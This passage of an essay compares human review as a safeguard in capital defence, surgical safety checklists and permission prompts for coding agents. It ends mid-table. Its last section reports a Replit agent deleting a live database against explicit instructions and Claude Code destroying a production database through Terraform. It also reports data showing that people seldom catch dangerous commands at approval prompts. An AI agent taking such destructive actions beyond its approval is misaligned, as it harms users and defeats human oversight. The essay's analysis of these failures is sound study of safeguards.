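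Outcomes have changed more than the procedure has. Texas has removed 19 people from death row since 2017 because of intellectual disability, more than a third of them from Harris County, according to Death Penalty Focus' *Texas commutes death sentence based on claim of intellectual disability*. One was Tomas Gallo. His lawyers and prosecutors filed joint findings that cited false testimony by Denkowski, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas criminal appeals court removes Tomas Gallo from death row* (2024). Gallo and Butler both won with the prosecutors' support, so these results are not good evidence that judges now check contested findings more carefully.

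The Court of Criminal Appeals has shown some willingness to re-examine cases. It stopped two of the seven executions scheduled for 2025 after the prisoners raised claims of innocence, according to the Texas Coalition to Abolish the Death Penalty's *Texas Death Penalty Developments in 2025* (2025). It also sent David Wood's case back to an El Paso court for more evidence. In a separate opinion in *Ex parte David Leonard Wood*, Presiding Judge Schenck (2025) welcomed the chance for a fuller examination but criticised the court for giving no reasons. Sending a case back does not guarantee a hearing. In an earlier Harris County case, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2013) noted that it had returned a claim to the trial court, which held no hearing and adopted the state's proposed findings.

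## Defence lawyers, exclusions and the Illinois reforms

Unlike the Harris County judges, who had little to gain from finding a mistake in a death sentence, defence lawyers are supposed to find mistakes, preferably before the trial ends. Their effect is hard to measure because defendants with money or strong cases tend to get different lawyers from everyone else. Philadelphia's courts unintentionally removed most of this difficulty.

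Since April 1993, a clerk in Philadelphia has kept a log book of murder defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. Every fifth defendant goes to the Defender Association, a non-profit office of salaried public defenders. The other four get private lawyers whom a judge appoints and the county pays. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this rotation to study 3,157 people charged between 1994 and 2005. A defendant's place in the log book has nothing to do with guilt, so the two groups should have been alike. They differed by no more than chance would explain on 29 characteristics, including age and criminal record.

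Many defendants later changed lawyers. Only 59% of those assigned to the Defender Association still had one of its lawyers at their formal arraignment, an early court hearing. Some had hired their own lawyers, and the Association had to give up other cases because it had already represented a witness or a co-defendant. It took replacement cases from the other group, so 15.5% of those defendants also ended up with a public defender. The assignment therefore changed the type of lawyer for only about 44% of defendants, and a simple comparison of the two groups would understate the effect of having a public defender.

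To correct for this, the researchers used a method called instrumental variables, dividing the difference in outcomes by 0.44. Among defendants assigned to appointed lawyers, 26.2% received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those assigned to public defenders. Dividing this 6.7-percentage-point gap by 0.44 gives about 15 points. The table shows the estimates after also adjusting for the defendants' records and charges.

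| Outcome | Assigned an appointed lawyer | Effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | No clear change |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower (a fall of 19%) |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower (62%) |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter (24%) |
| Death sentence | 1.3% | Too rare to tell |

The result for murder convictions is the least secure, because without the adjustments it shrinks to 5 points, which could be due to chance. The result for life sentences is much more secure, and it also appears in comparisons of people charged over the same killing. No client whom the Association represented at trial had ever received a death sentence, but death sentences were too rare for the study to show whether the Association's lawyers prevented them.

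A lighter sentence is not necessarily more accurate, and the study cannot show which outcomes were right. But the two kinds of lawyer had the same mix of cases. If each case had one correct sentence, at least 16 in every 100 defendants would have received the wrong sentence with one kind of lawyer or the other.

### Why the public defenders did better

Anderson and Heaton interviewed 20 judges and lawyers to find out what caused the gap. Appointed lawyers received a flat $2,000 to prepare for a murder trial and up to $400 for each day in court. They could therefore earn more by going to trial, but not by preparing longer. Federal capital trials took an average of 1,889 hours of lawyers' time. Two appointed lawyers who shared that much preparation in Philadelphia would have earned just over $2 an hour.

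The judges who appointed these lawyers had crowded calendars, and the courts paid the fees from their own budget. Some interviewees thought that a lawyer who filed many motions or asked for several experts risked losing future appointments, though at least one appointed lawyer denied that this affected anyone's work. Public defenders had fixed salaries and their own budget for experts. Two defenders worked on each murder case from the start, with help from investigators and from mitigation specialists, often social workers, who searched the client's life for reasons for leniency.

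The public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty than the appointed lawyers' clients. Since about the same share of both groups were convicted of at least one charge, the public defenders probably persuaded more clients to admit a lesser charge and so avoid a life sentence. Persuading a client to do this takes trust, which lawyers build over many visits. One appointed lawyer told the researchers that time with the client was "highly overrated".

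The study can't separate the effects of pay, independence and teamwork, and private lawyers with the same resources might do as well. Philadelphia also paid private lawyers unusually little. A similar study of federal courts found that public defenders shortened sentences by 16%, compared with 31% in Philadelphia. Anderson had worked for eight years in another unit of the Defender Association, but the log book made it unlikely that this affected the results.

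A public defender can investigate and change the case, unlike the judges and supervisors who sign off on other people's work. Similarly, the safety lead in the experiments with AI teams could rewrite the program instead of only approving it.

### Virginia's capital defenders

Virginia provides evidence on death sentences themselves, although it is harder to say what caused the change there. In 2004 the state set up four regional offices whose lawyers and investigators worked only on capital cases. Courts had previously relied mostly on poorly paid private lawyers. Virginia sentenced 40 people to death between 1998 and 2005 and 6 between 2006 and April 2015, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. The yearly rate fell by about 87%, while death sentences nationally fell by roughly half.

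In *The Decline of the Virginia (and American) Death Penalty*, Garrett (2017) compared all 21 trials from 2005 to 2015 in which a judge or jury considered a death sentence with 20 earlier ones. The average sentencing hearing had grown from less than two days to four. The defence called an average of 15 witnesses, up from 5, while the prosecution's average stayed at 11, according to Inquirer News' *Virginia study*. Eleven of the 21 recent hearings ended in a life sentence.

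In one case, five lawyers and five investigators defended John Rogers, whom the jury had found guilty of rape and murder. They called 21 witnesses at the sentencing hearing, including a younger brother whom Rogers had tried to protect from their violent father. One juror later wrote that the jury had split six to six before agreeing on life imprisonment.

Legal changes cannot explain the decline in Virginia's death sentences, because the law had hardly changed. Life without parole had been available since 1995, and judges had to tell juries about it from 1999, but death sentences rose again in the late 1990s before they fell. Falling murder rates probably contributed. The comparison of trials is also limited, because the 20 earlier trials were the ones a defence resource centre happened to have on file. Still, North Carolina created an office similar to Virginia's and had a similar decline,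 while death sentences fell less steeply in Florida, which had no such office.

Desai and Garrett (2019), in *The State of the Death Penalty*, looked for the same pattern nationally, using data from 1979 to 2015. States without a capital defence office imposed about four more death sentences a year than expected with one, after adjusting for the number of murders and lasting differences between states. Another model, which estimates proportional effects, implies about three times as many. Making life without parole available had a smaller and less consistent effect, and moving the final decision from judges to juries had no reliable effect.

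These are correlations, since the offices were not assigned to states at random. A state may create one because its politicians are already uneasy about executions, in which case death sentences might have fallen anyway. Local habits also matter. Garrett describes a "muscle memory effect" in The Marshall Project's *What's Behind the Decline in the Death Penalty* (2017), where counties keep imposing death sentences because they have done so before. But Philadelphia's rotation shows that better-supported lawyers can change the outcome of murder cases, so it is reasonable to think that such lawyers caused a good part of Virginia's decline.

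Virginia abolished the death penalty in 2021. On the Oxford Law Blogs (2021), Garrett regretted that the state would also lose its capital defender offices, because their investigators and social workers could help defendants in many other cases.

### Two bans on execution

A good lawyer makes a just outcome more likely but cannot guarantee it. The Supreme Court has gone further by forbidding the execution of people with intellectual disabilities (*Atkins v. Virginia*, 2002) and of anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime (*Roper v. Simmons*, 2005). These rules are prohibitions rather than procedural safeguards, but someone still has to decide whom they cover.

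A birth certificate is usually enough to decide whether *Roper* applies. Texas had 29 of the country's 71 death row prisoners sentenced for crimes they committed before turning 18. *Reversal Rates in Capital Cases in Texas, 2000–2020* notes that all those with pending cases could have their death sentences overturned. The state courts' attitude to the death penalty made no difference because the courts had nothing to interpret.

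In *Atkins*, the Court left the states to decide how to identify intellectual disability. Between 2002 and 2013, 45 Texas prisoners claimed to be intellectually disabled, and 8 of them (18%) succeeded. The national success rate was 63% from 2002 to 2008 and 43% from 2009 to 2013. Even at the lower national rate, about 19 of the Texas prisoners would have succeeded. Weaker claims in Texas may explain some of the gap, but success rates were generally lower in states with more demanding tests.

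Texas's test for intellectual disability was unusual. Its highest criminal court had told judges to consider questions such as whether the prisoner could lie effectively and whether the crime had required planning. Many people with mild intellectual disabilities can lie effectively and make plans. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in Bobby Moore's case in 2017. Nobody knows how many of the prisoners Texas had executed by then would have been spared by a proper test.

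A prohibition that depends on something as easy to check as a date of birth leaves less room for evasion, but it works well only if what it measures is close to what matters. Such rules can be crude. *Roper* protects a mature 17-year-old but not an immature defendant who killed someone the day after turning 18. Florida tried to make *Atkins* equally simple by refusing to consider further evidence of disability from anyone who scored above 70 on an IQ test. The Supreme Court struck this rule down in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) because the tests have a margin of error.

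### Illinois

Illinois tried to fix its death penalty more thoroughly than perhaps any other state. Between 1977, when it reinstated the penalty, and January 2000, it executed 12 people and exonerated 13 death row prisoners. Desai and Garrett note that a 1999 newspaper investigation found that 26 of the state's death row prisoners had received a new trial or sentencing because their lawyers had been incompetent.

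The best-known of the 13 was Anthony Porter. In September 1998, about two days before he was due to be executed, the state's Supreme Court delayed the execution because of doubts about whether he could understand his punishment, not about his guilt. Journalism students used the time to re-examine the case, another man confessed, and Porter went free. In 2014 prosecutors had that man's conviction thrown out because of how a private investigator had obtained the confession, so it is still disputed who committed the murders. Either way, the ordinary appeals had not uncovered the doubts about Porter's conviction.

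On 31 January 2000, Governor George Ryan, a Republican who had supported the death penalty, suspended all executions. He appointed a commission that included prosecutors and defence lawyers, and in April 2002 it made 85 recommendations. It recommended that police record interrogations in murder cases and change how they ran identity parades. It also proposed cutting the list of circumstances that make a murder eligible for death from 20 to 5, and having a statewide panel review every prosecutor's decision to seek it. Another recommendation would bar courts from imposing death when the conviction rested only on the testimony of a single eyewitness, an accomplice or a jailhouse informant. The members agreed unanimously that no system could guarantee that Illinois would never again sentence an innocent person to death.

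The legislature had not passed the main proposals when Ryan left office in January 2003. In his last days as governor, he pardoned four men who said Chicago police had tortured them into confessing, and commuted the sentences of the other 167 people on death row.

Later that year the legislature did pass substantial reforms. Police had to record interrogations in murder cases, and judges had to hold a hearing on a jailhouse informant's reliability before the informant could testify in a capital trial. Prisoners gained better access to DNA testing. The state's Supreme Court could now set aside a death sentence it considered fundamentally unjust, even if the trial had followed the rules.

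Legislators refused to shorten the eligibility list to five items or to create the statewide panel. They also weakened the commission's proposal to ban death sentences in cases that rested on unsupported testimony. The new law said only that a judge "may" rule out the death penalty in those cases. It would still have spared some defendants if judges used the power, but it left the result to the judge's discretion, much as Georgia's law had left it to the jury's.

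Almost no direct evidence shows whether these reforms reduced wrongful death sentences. Ryan's successors kept the moratorium, so the state executed no one. New death sentences were also rare, and only 15 people were on death row by 2011. If one death sentence in 20 had been wrong before the reforms and the reforms achieved nothing, the chance that all 15 prisoners were guilty would still be about 46% (0.95^15). Even a perfect record would therefore have been weak evidence that the reforms worked, and any innocent prisoners would probably have needed many more years to prove their innocence.

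Illinois tested one change, a new lineup method, in a pilot in three cities, and it appeared to produce more errors. Under the new method, witnesses saw photographs or people one at a time, shown by an officer who did not know which was the suspect. Under the old method, witnesses saw them all together, shown by an officer who did know. Witnesses picked someone the police knew to be innocent about 9% of the time under the new method, compared with about 3% under the old one. But the pilot changed two things at once, and officers who knew who the suspect was may have steered witnesses away from wrong choices or failed to record them. The old method may therefore have looked more accurate than it was.

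In March 2011, Governor Pat Quinn signed a law abolishing the death penalty and commuted the 15 remaining death sentences. He had supported capital punishment but concluded that the state could not make it free of mistakes. Of the Illinois measures, only the moratorium and abolition certainly prevented wrongful executions, and they did so by preventing all executions.

### How regulation made the death penalty expensive

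The Supreme Court's rules also made capital cases slow and expensive, which is why Steiker and Steiker came to think the rules had weakened the death penalty. Their 2012 article contrasts those rules with earlier reforms that had coexisted with the death penalty for a century or more, such as moving executions behind prison walls and adopting less painful methods. The modern rules created a specialised group of defence lawyers and shifted the focus of trials from guilt to punishment. A trial about whether someone deserves to die can cover the defendant's entire life, and years of review follow.

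Anderson and Heaton cite federal figures for cases between 1998 and 2004. When the government sought death, the medians were 2,014 hours of lawyers' time and $273,901. When it could have sought death but did not, they were 436 hours and $42,148. Some of that gap must exist because prosecutors seek death in more complicated cases, but the second trial, for sentencing, adds a great deal of work on its own.

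This burden varies widely between states. From the 1970s to 2014, Texas and Virginia carried out 620 executions, while California and Pennsylvania carried out 16 despite imposing more death sentences. In a 2014 article, the Steikers concluded that regulation had largely replaced "a lottery for death sentences with a lottery for executions", according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *LAW REVIEWS* (2014). Reducing executions this way doesn't necessarily spare the people with the strongest claims, because so much depends on which state sentenced them.

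The Steikers probably give the Supreme Court too much credit. Desai and Garrett point out that the Court never required states to create capital defence offices or spend any minimum amount on defence. States did that themselves, some partly to save money, because a permanent office can cost less than appointing lawyers case by case. But the Court's rulings made it harder for a state to defend a death sentence when the trial lawyer had barely investigated, which gave states a reason to pay for better work.

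Falling crime does not explain the decline in death sentences by itself either. Murders in the United States fell by 10% at most between 2000 and 2011, while death sentences dropped from about 16 per thousand murders in 1999 to fewer than 5. Publicity about innocent prisoners is a strong rival explanation, but its effect is hard to separate from that of cost because states worried about innocence often adopted more expensive safeguards.

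### Sentences and executions since 2020

In their 2016 book *Courting Death*, the Steikers predicted that the Supreme Court would abolish the death penalty within ten to twenty years if it became no more conservative, but it has since become considerably more conservative. Trends outside the Court fit their account better, at least until recently. *Abolition in Waiting* reports that executions had stayed at 25 or fewer a year for six years, compared with an average of 77 from 1997 to 2002. New death sentences had fallen from more than 300 a year in the mid-1990s to 18 in each of the latest two years, though the pandemic closed many courts during that time.

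Executions nationwide then rose sharply, from 11 in 2021 to 25 in 2024 and 47 in 2025, the most since 2009. Florida carried out 19 of the 2025 executions, more than twice its previous record since the 1970s. But new death sentences remained below 30 a year through 2025, and the Death Penalty Information Center's mid-year update for 2026 found that jurors were still rejecting them.

The rise in executions is evidence against the idea that regulation will gradually end them. Most of the people executed in 2025 had been on death row for years, often decades. The state had already paid for their trials and appeals, so executing them cost comparatively little more. In Florida, the governor decides when to sign a death warrant, and a governor who wants more executions can choose from a long list of prisoners whose main appeals are over. Expensive procedures discourage prosecutors from starting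 new capital cases, but they do much less to stop an execution once the trial and appeals are finished.

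## The surgical safety checklist

A surgical team can complete a safety checklist in a few minutes, whereas defending a capital case can take thousands of hours. Surgery is also irreversible, since a surgeon who removes a healthy kidney by mistake cannot restore it. But surgery is much easier to study than the death penalty, because hospitals perform so many operations that researchers can compare death rates with and without the checklist. In one trial, they randomly chose which surgical departments would start using it first.

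The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its checklist in 2008. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three pauses. Before anaesthesia, at least a nurse and an anaesthetist go through the "sign in", and the patient confirms what the operation is. Just before the first cut, everybody in the room joins the "time out", when the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each raise their concerns. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse reads out the "sign out" items and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

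| Pause | What the team confirms | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Identity, operation, consent and a mark on the site | Operating on the wrong person or body part |
| Sign in | A working oxygen monitor | Unnoticed lack of oxygen |
| Sign in | Known allergies | A dangerous drug reaction |
| Sign in | Breathing risks and the right equipment | Failing to get air into an unconscious patient |
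| Sign in | Drip lines and fluids if heavy bleeding is likely | Delay in replacing lost blood |
| Time out | Everyone's name and role | Staying silent about a problem |
| Time out | Identity, site and operation again, with scans on display | A mix-up since the sign in |
| Time out | Expected difficulties, sterility and equipment | Being unprepared for a foreseeable crisis |
| Time out | Antibiotics within the last hour, if needed | Wound infection |
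| Sign out | Counts of needles, sponges and instruments | Leaving an object in the body |
| Sign out | The patient's name on any specimen | Giving a patient someone else's test result |
| Sign out | Equipment faults and concerns about recovery | Repeating a fault or missing a complication |

The checklist item most like an approval gate is the check of the patient's identity and the surgical site. The main studies measured deaths and complications such as infections, but did not report how often surgeons operated on the wrong person or body part, which is far rarer.

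### Eight hospitals

Haynes's team tested the checklist in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, a town in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication from 11.0% to 7.0%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

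At one hospital, the checklist may have worked by improving the use of antibiotics. Staff gave them correctly to 30% of patients before the checklist and 96% afterwards, while the rate of wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Another hospital's results are harder to explain. Complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, although the share of patients who received all six of the safety steps that researchers tracked was 94% both before and after the checklist. The conversations may have helped in ways the researchers did not track, or something other than the checklist may have reduced complications.

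The overall effect is also suspiciously large. Haynes and colleagues cite evidence that at least half of surgical complications are avoidable. If exactly half are, the fall in the complication rate from 11% to 7% means the checklist prevented about 73% of avoidable complications, even though teams using it missed at least one of the six steps for 43% of patients.

### Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. Their study covered 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and chance could explain both changes.

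That does not prove that the checklist had no effect. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The margin of error for the odds of death is from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out anything like the halving that Haynes's team found but is consistent with a useful benefit. The hospitals also performed about 3% fewer operations in the later period, so there was no sign that a feeling of safety led to more surgery.

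### The Norwegian trial

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial at two Norwegian hospitals, in which every group eventually used the checklist but started in random order. Randomizing individual operations would have been difficult, because a team that had used the checklist in the morning would remember it in the afternoon.

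The groups were five surgical specialties, none of which used the checklist for the first three months. Orthopaedics then started, and the others followed at intervals of three to four weeks. During the rollout, some specialties used the checklist while others did not, which helps to separate its effect from any general improvement in care.

The complication rate fell from 19.9% to 12.4% across all operations after the checklist was introduced. It was 11.5% in the 73% of those operations in which teams completed all three parts, but the overall rate is the fairer figure because teams may have left the checklist incomplete when a case was urgent or difficult. The two later rates imply a rate of about 15% in operations without a complete checklist, still well below 19.9%. Partial use may have helped, or the mix of patients may have changed.

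The mix of operations changed during the trial. Because orthopaedics started first, it supplied 55% of the operations with a complete checklist but only 33% of those done before the checklist was introduced. Heart and chest surgery had far more complications than orthopaedics, though its share hardly changed. After the researchers adjusted for specialty, time and patients' health, the checklist still roughly halved the odds of a complication. But they treated operations within a specialty as independent, and randomising only five groups can easily leave them unbalanced. The trial is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, though less conclusive than readers might expect of a randomised trial.

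| Study | Operations before and after | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Norway | 2,212 and 3,083 | 1.6% to 1.0% | 19.9% to 12.4% |

The Norwegian death rates cover only patients whose teams completed the checklist, and chance could explain the fall in those rates. Complication rates are not comparable between studies because the Norwegian researchers also counted minor complications, while the Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which miss many complications.

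Meta-analyses have not settled whether the checklist prevents harm. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, systematically reviewed the meta-analyses of the WHO checklist and found three. They estimated reductions of about a quarter in deaths and 27% to 44% in complications. He rated confidence in all three as "critically low", partly because of flaws in how they combined results and assessed the effect of unpublished studies. Most of the underlying studies were observational.

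*The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery*, which supplied one of those meta-analyses, also compared outcomes for 44,814 patients at 497 hospitals in 27 countries. The odds of death were about half as high for patients whose teams used the checklist, but complications were equally common. Good hospitals may be more likely both to use a checklist and to rescue patients when complications occur, which could explain the difference in deaths.

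### Why the results differ

The Ontario researchers' short follow-up, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), is subtitled "Overpromised or Underdelivered?", and either is possible. The results on deaths conflict less than they seem to, because the eight hospitals had only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 afterwards. With so few deaths, the true reduction could have been as small as 18%, which is just within Ontario's margin of error. The results on complications are too far apart to reconcile in this way.

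Both studies compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, so that design alone cannot explain the gap between their findings. But it probably exaggerated the improvement more at the eight hospitals, because they had joined a safety programme and knew that researchers were measuring their results, and people often work better under scrutiny. Having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but staff would have known about the study either way. Urbach and colleagues add that when thousands of hospitals adopt a checklist, some will improve by chance, and those are more likely to publish.

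There is only weak evidence for another explanation, that Ontario's hospitals were already so safe that they had little room to improve. Complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the four richer cities that Haynes's team studied, which included Toronto. The death rate among Ontario's emergency patients was 4.51%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but it fell only to 4.12%.

Ontario's teams may instead have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reported that the Harvard patient-safety expert Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial published with the study. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach's team cite, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with before the checklist was introduced,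 the odds of death were 77% lower when staff fully completed it, 16% higher when they completed part of it and 57% higher when they did not use it.

The checklist cannot explain all of those Dutch figures, because leaving it out should not make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed. Teams probably skip it more often when a patient is already in serious danger. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled it in for 38% of emergency operations.

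By a rough calculation, box-ticking could explain Ontario's results only if teams performed the checklist poorly in most operations. Suppose the checklist cuts deaths by 47%, as in the eight hospitals, but only when teams perform it as well as those hospitals did, and otherwise has no effect. Ontario's estimated fall of about 9% would then mean that teams performed it that well in about one operation in five. A 20% fall, the largest within the margin of error, would mean they did so in 43% of operations. Teams may have performed the checklist that poorly, but its true effect may also be smaller than 47%.

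Training could explain why teams performed the checklist better in some places. Each of the eight hospitals had a local leader and support from management, and the researchers sent a training video, held a conference call and visited. The Norwegian hospitals gave standard lectures. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, credits the trial's success to this kind of structured introduction. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals also ran an educational programme, but the ministry did not require formal team training.

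de Wit, Huisman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing intraoperative conditions in patients undergoing elective colorectal surgery*, tried to separate a checklist from the support around it. At ten hospitals, bowel surgeons paused before joining two ends of bowel and checked for six risks, such as low body temperature. Some hospitals used only this checklist. Others also had set measures for reducing each risk and regular feedback on how well staff followed them. Complications affected 26.6% of patients with the checklist alone and 18.3% of those with the added support.

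The support probably explains only part of that gap, because it reduced the average number of risks per patient only from 1.81 to 1.63. The researchers did not assign hospitals at random or include a group without a checklist. Training alone is not reliably effective either. *Maximizing Surgical Success by Aligning Interventions to Outcomes* (2025), a review of 575 studies, found that education and policy mostly improved things like workplace culture, while changes to equipment and technology, and aids such as checklists, also improved results for patients.

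### What teams said and what they recorded

A hospital can have a sound checklist and perfect records of its use even when staff perform it badly. At least some items on the WHO checklist have fairly good support. Haynes's team cite earlier studies in which giving antibiotics at the right time reduced wound infections by 33% to 88%. But that evidence can't show whether a team discusses antibiotics before a particular operation, and hospitals usually rely on their own records to find out.

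*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared checklist records with video of the same 45 operations in a Copenhagen operating room. The hospital used its own 28-item version of the checklist, which a nurse ticked off on a computer. The records showed that teams had completed 89% of the items, but in the videos they said only 47% of the items aloud at the right time.

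| Item | Operations where the team said it | Operations where the nurse ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before anaesthesia | 45 | 39 |
| Allergies | 37 | 40 |
| Difficulties the surgeon expects | 31 | 41 |
| Need for antibiotics | 5 | 31 |
| Team introductions | 3 | 43 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 | 31 |
| Sterility | 0 | 40 |

Many physical safeguards were in place even when the checklist was done badly. Staff counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, though often too early for the researchers to give them credit, and they checked oxygen monitors without announcing it. Introductions, however, have no effect unless people say them. The time out usually lasted about 40 seconds.

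The problem extends beyond the one room in one hospital that the study covered. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports 854 direct observations at ten hospitals in Colorado, where hospitals had described checklists as standard practice. Teams often did not fully comply, and some specialties did worse than others.

Ontario's official figures recorded only whether a team had used the checklist in each operation. By that measure, the Copenhagen room's own records would have given it a score of at least 93%. A team can tick the checklist without doing the checks, just as a judge can sign findings without reading them or a programmer can click "approve" out of habit. We therefore cannot tell from Ontario's 98% whether a good checklist failed or teams hardly performed it.

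*Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies and found that only 38% gave any description of how teams completed the checklist. In those studies, the benefits for communication and safety culture were clearer than the benefits for patients. The checklist may prevent harm by improving communication, but it could also make staff feel safer without making patients much safer.

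## Permission prompts for coding agents

A programmer working with a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, by Anthropic's estimate, while a surgical team runs through its checklist once per operation. Claude Code still shows these prompts in Manual mode, according to Anthropic's guide to the agent's modes. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder's contents, run without a prompt.

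A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and the question of whether to proceed. The user can approve the command once, approve it and all similar commands from then on, approve it and hand later decisions to an automatic classifier, or refuse. After a refusal the agent stops, unless the user adds a comment explaining the refusal, in which case the agent continues and takes the comment into account.

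When a user chooses to approve all similar commands, Claude Code saves the answer as a rule that also applies to later sessions on the same project, so one click can remove the prompt for hundreds of future commands. Users can also write rules that block commands. But rules match the text of a command, not its effect, and Anthropic warns that a blocking rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the agent can run the same program by writing the command differently.

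A program enforces a permission prompt, whereas a model may or may not follow an instruction. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database and then wrote that it had violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, Fortune reported. Apparently no program forced the agent to wait for that approval.

### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the database behind DataTalks.Club's online courses, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. It did this through Terraform, a tool that the owner, Alexey Grigorev, teaches. Terraform builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what it has built in a state file. Its "plan" command shows what would change, "apply" makes the changes, and "destroy" removes everything recorded in the state file.

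*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is Grigorev's account of the incident, and Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds some details. He was setting up a second website and wanted it to share the course platform's infrastructure to save $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code recommended keeping the two separate, but he overruled it. He was also working on a new laptop and had left the state file, Terraform's list of what it had already built, on the old one. Without that file, Terraform treated everything as missing and planned to build about a hundred items instead of the five or six Grigorev expected. He had switched permission prompts off, so the agent was already building them while he was still wondering why there were so many.

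Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to show him a list of the duplicates, then delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file in an archive. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the list of duplicates with a list of the live platform, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then suggested that a single "destroy" would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. That made sense to him, so he let it go ahead, and the command removed the database, the network and the servers.

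Fortune (2026) correctly traced the loss to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop", but left out the safeguards that should have caught the mistake. Grigorev had turned the permission prompts off. Terraform produces a plan for a person to read before anything changes, but he had delegated that step to the agent too. He also relied on nightly backups, not knowing that Amazon deletes a database's automatic backups along with the database. He got the data back only because Amazon still had a copy that he could not see.

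Permission prompts would probably have prevented the loss if he had left them on, but only at an early stage. A prompt would have paused the first "apply" while he puzzled over the hundred items, and without the duplicates there would have been nothing to clean up. A prompt an hour later would have helped much less. It would have shown the command "terraform destroy", which he had already agreed to, but not that the state file now described the live platform, which he didn't know.

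### What users approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Users evidently do say no when a request covers a whole piece of work, is described in ordinary language, and comes up less often. The two rates are not fully comparable, because most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval, while a user who rejects a plan may only want a detail changed. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. The increase could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent was making fewer bad requests.

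Many actions never produce a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips prompts, as Grigorev's did. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything, so they in effect permitted nearly every command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

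Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands when they do get a permission prompt. A research vendor hired paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in a prompt during each tester's session, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

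The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had let through, so using both would have stopped 943. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people and the classifier tend to miss the same commands, so adding a person as a second check would help less than one might hope.

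Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Randomly timing the dangerous prompt would partly address this problem, but Anthropic does not report whether the timing was random.

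The company published these figures to justify switching to the classifier, which it calls auto mode, so it had an interest in making manual approval look weak. The testers also had none of their own data at stake, and the test did not count how many harmless commands they or the classifier stopped. But these problems can't easily explain such a large gap. Even if real users stopped three times as many harmful commands as the testers did, they would stop only about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

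If the test is a fair guide, most of the requests that users refuse are harmless. The 97% approval rate means that users refuse 30 of every 1,000 prompts. Even if 5% of requests were dangerous, catching 13.6% of them would account for only about 7 of those refusals. Users may refuse a harmless command because they have changed their minds or want the work done another way.

### How much harm gets through

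The table compares the two catch rates using the formula for harm that passes a gate, again for an assumed 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong.

| Gate | Catch rate | Wrong actions that pass | Growth in actions that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 19.0 | 5% |
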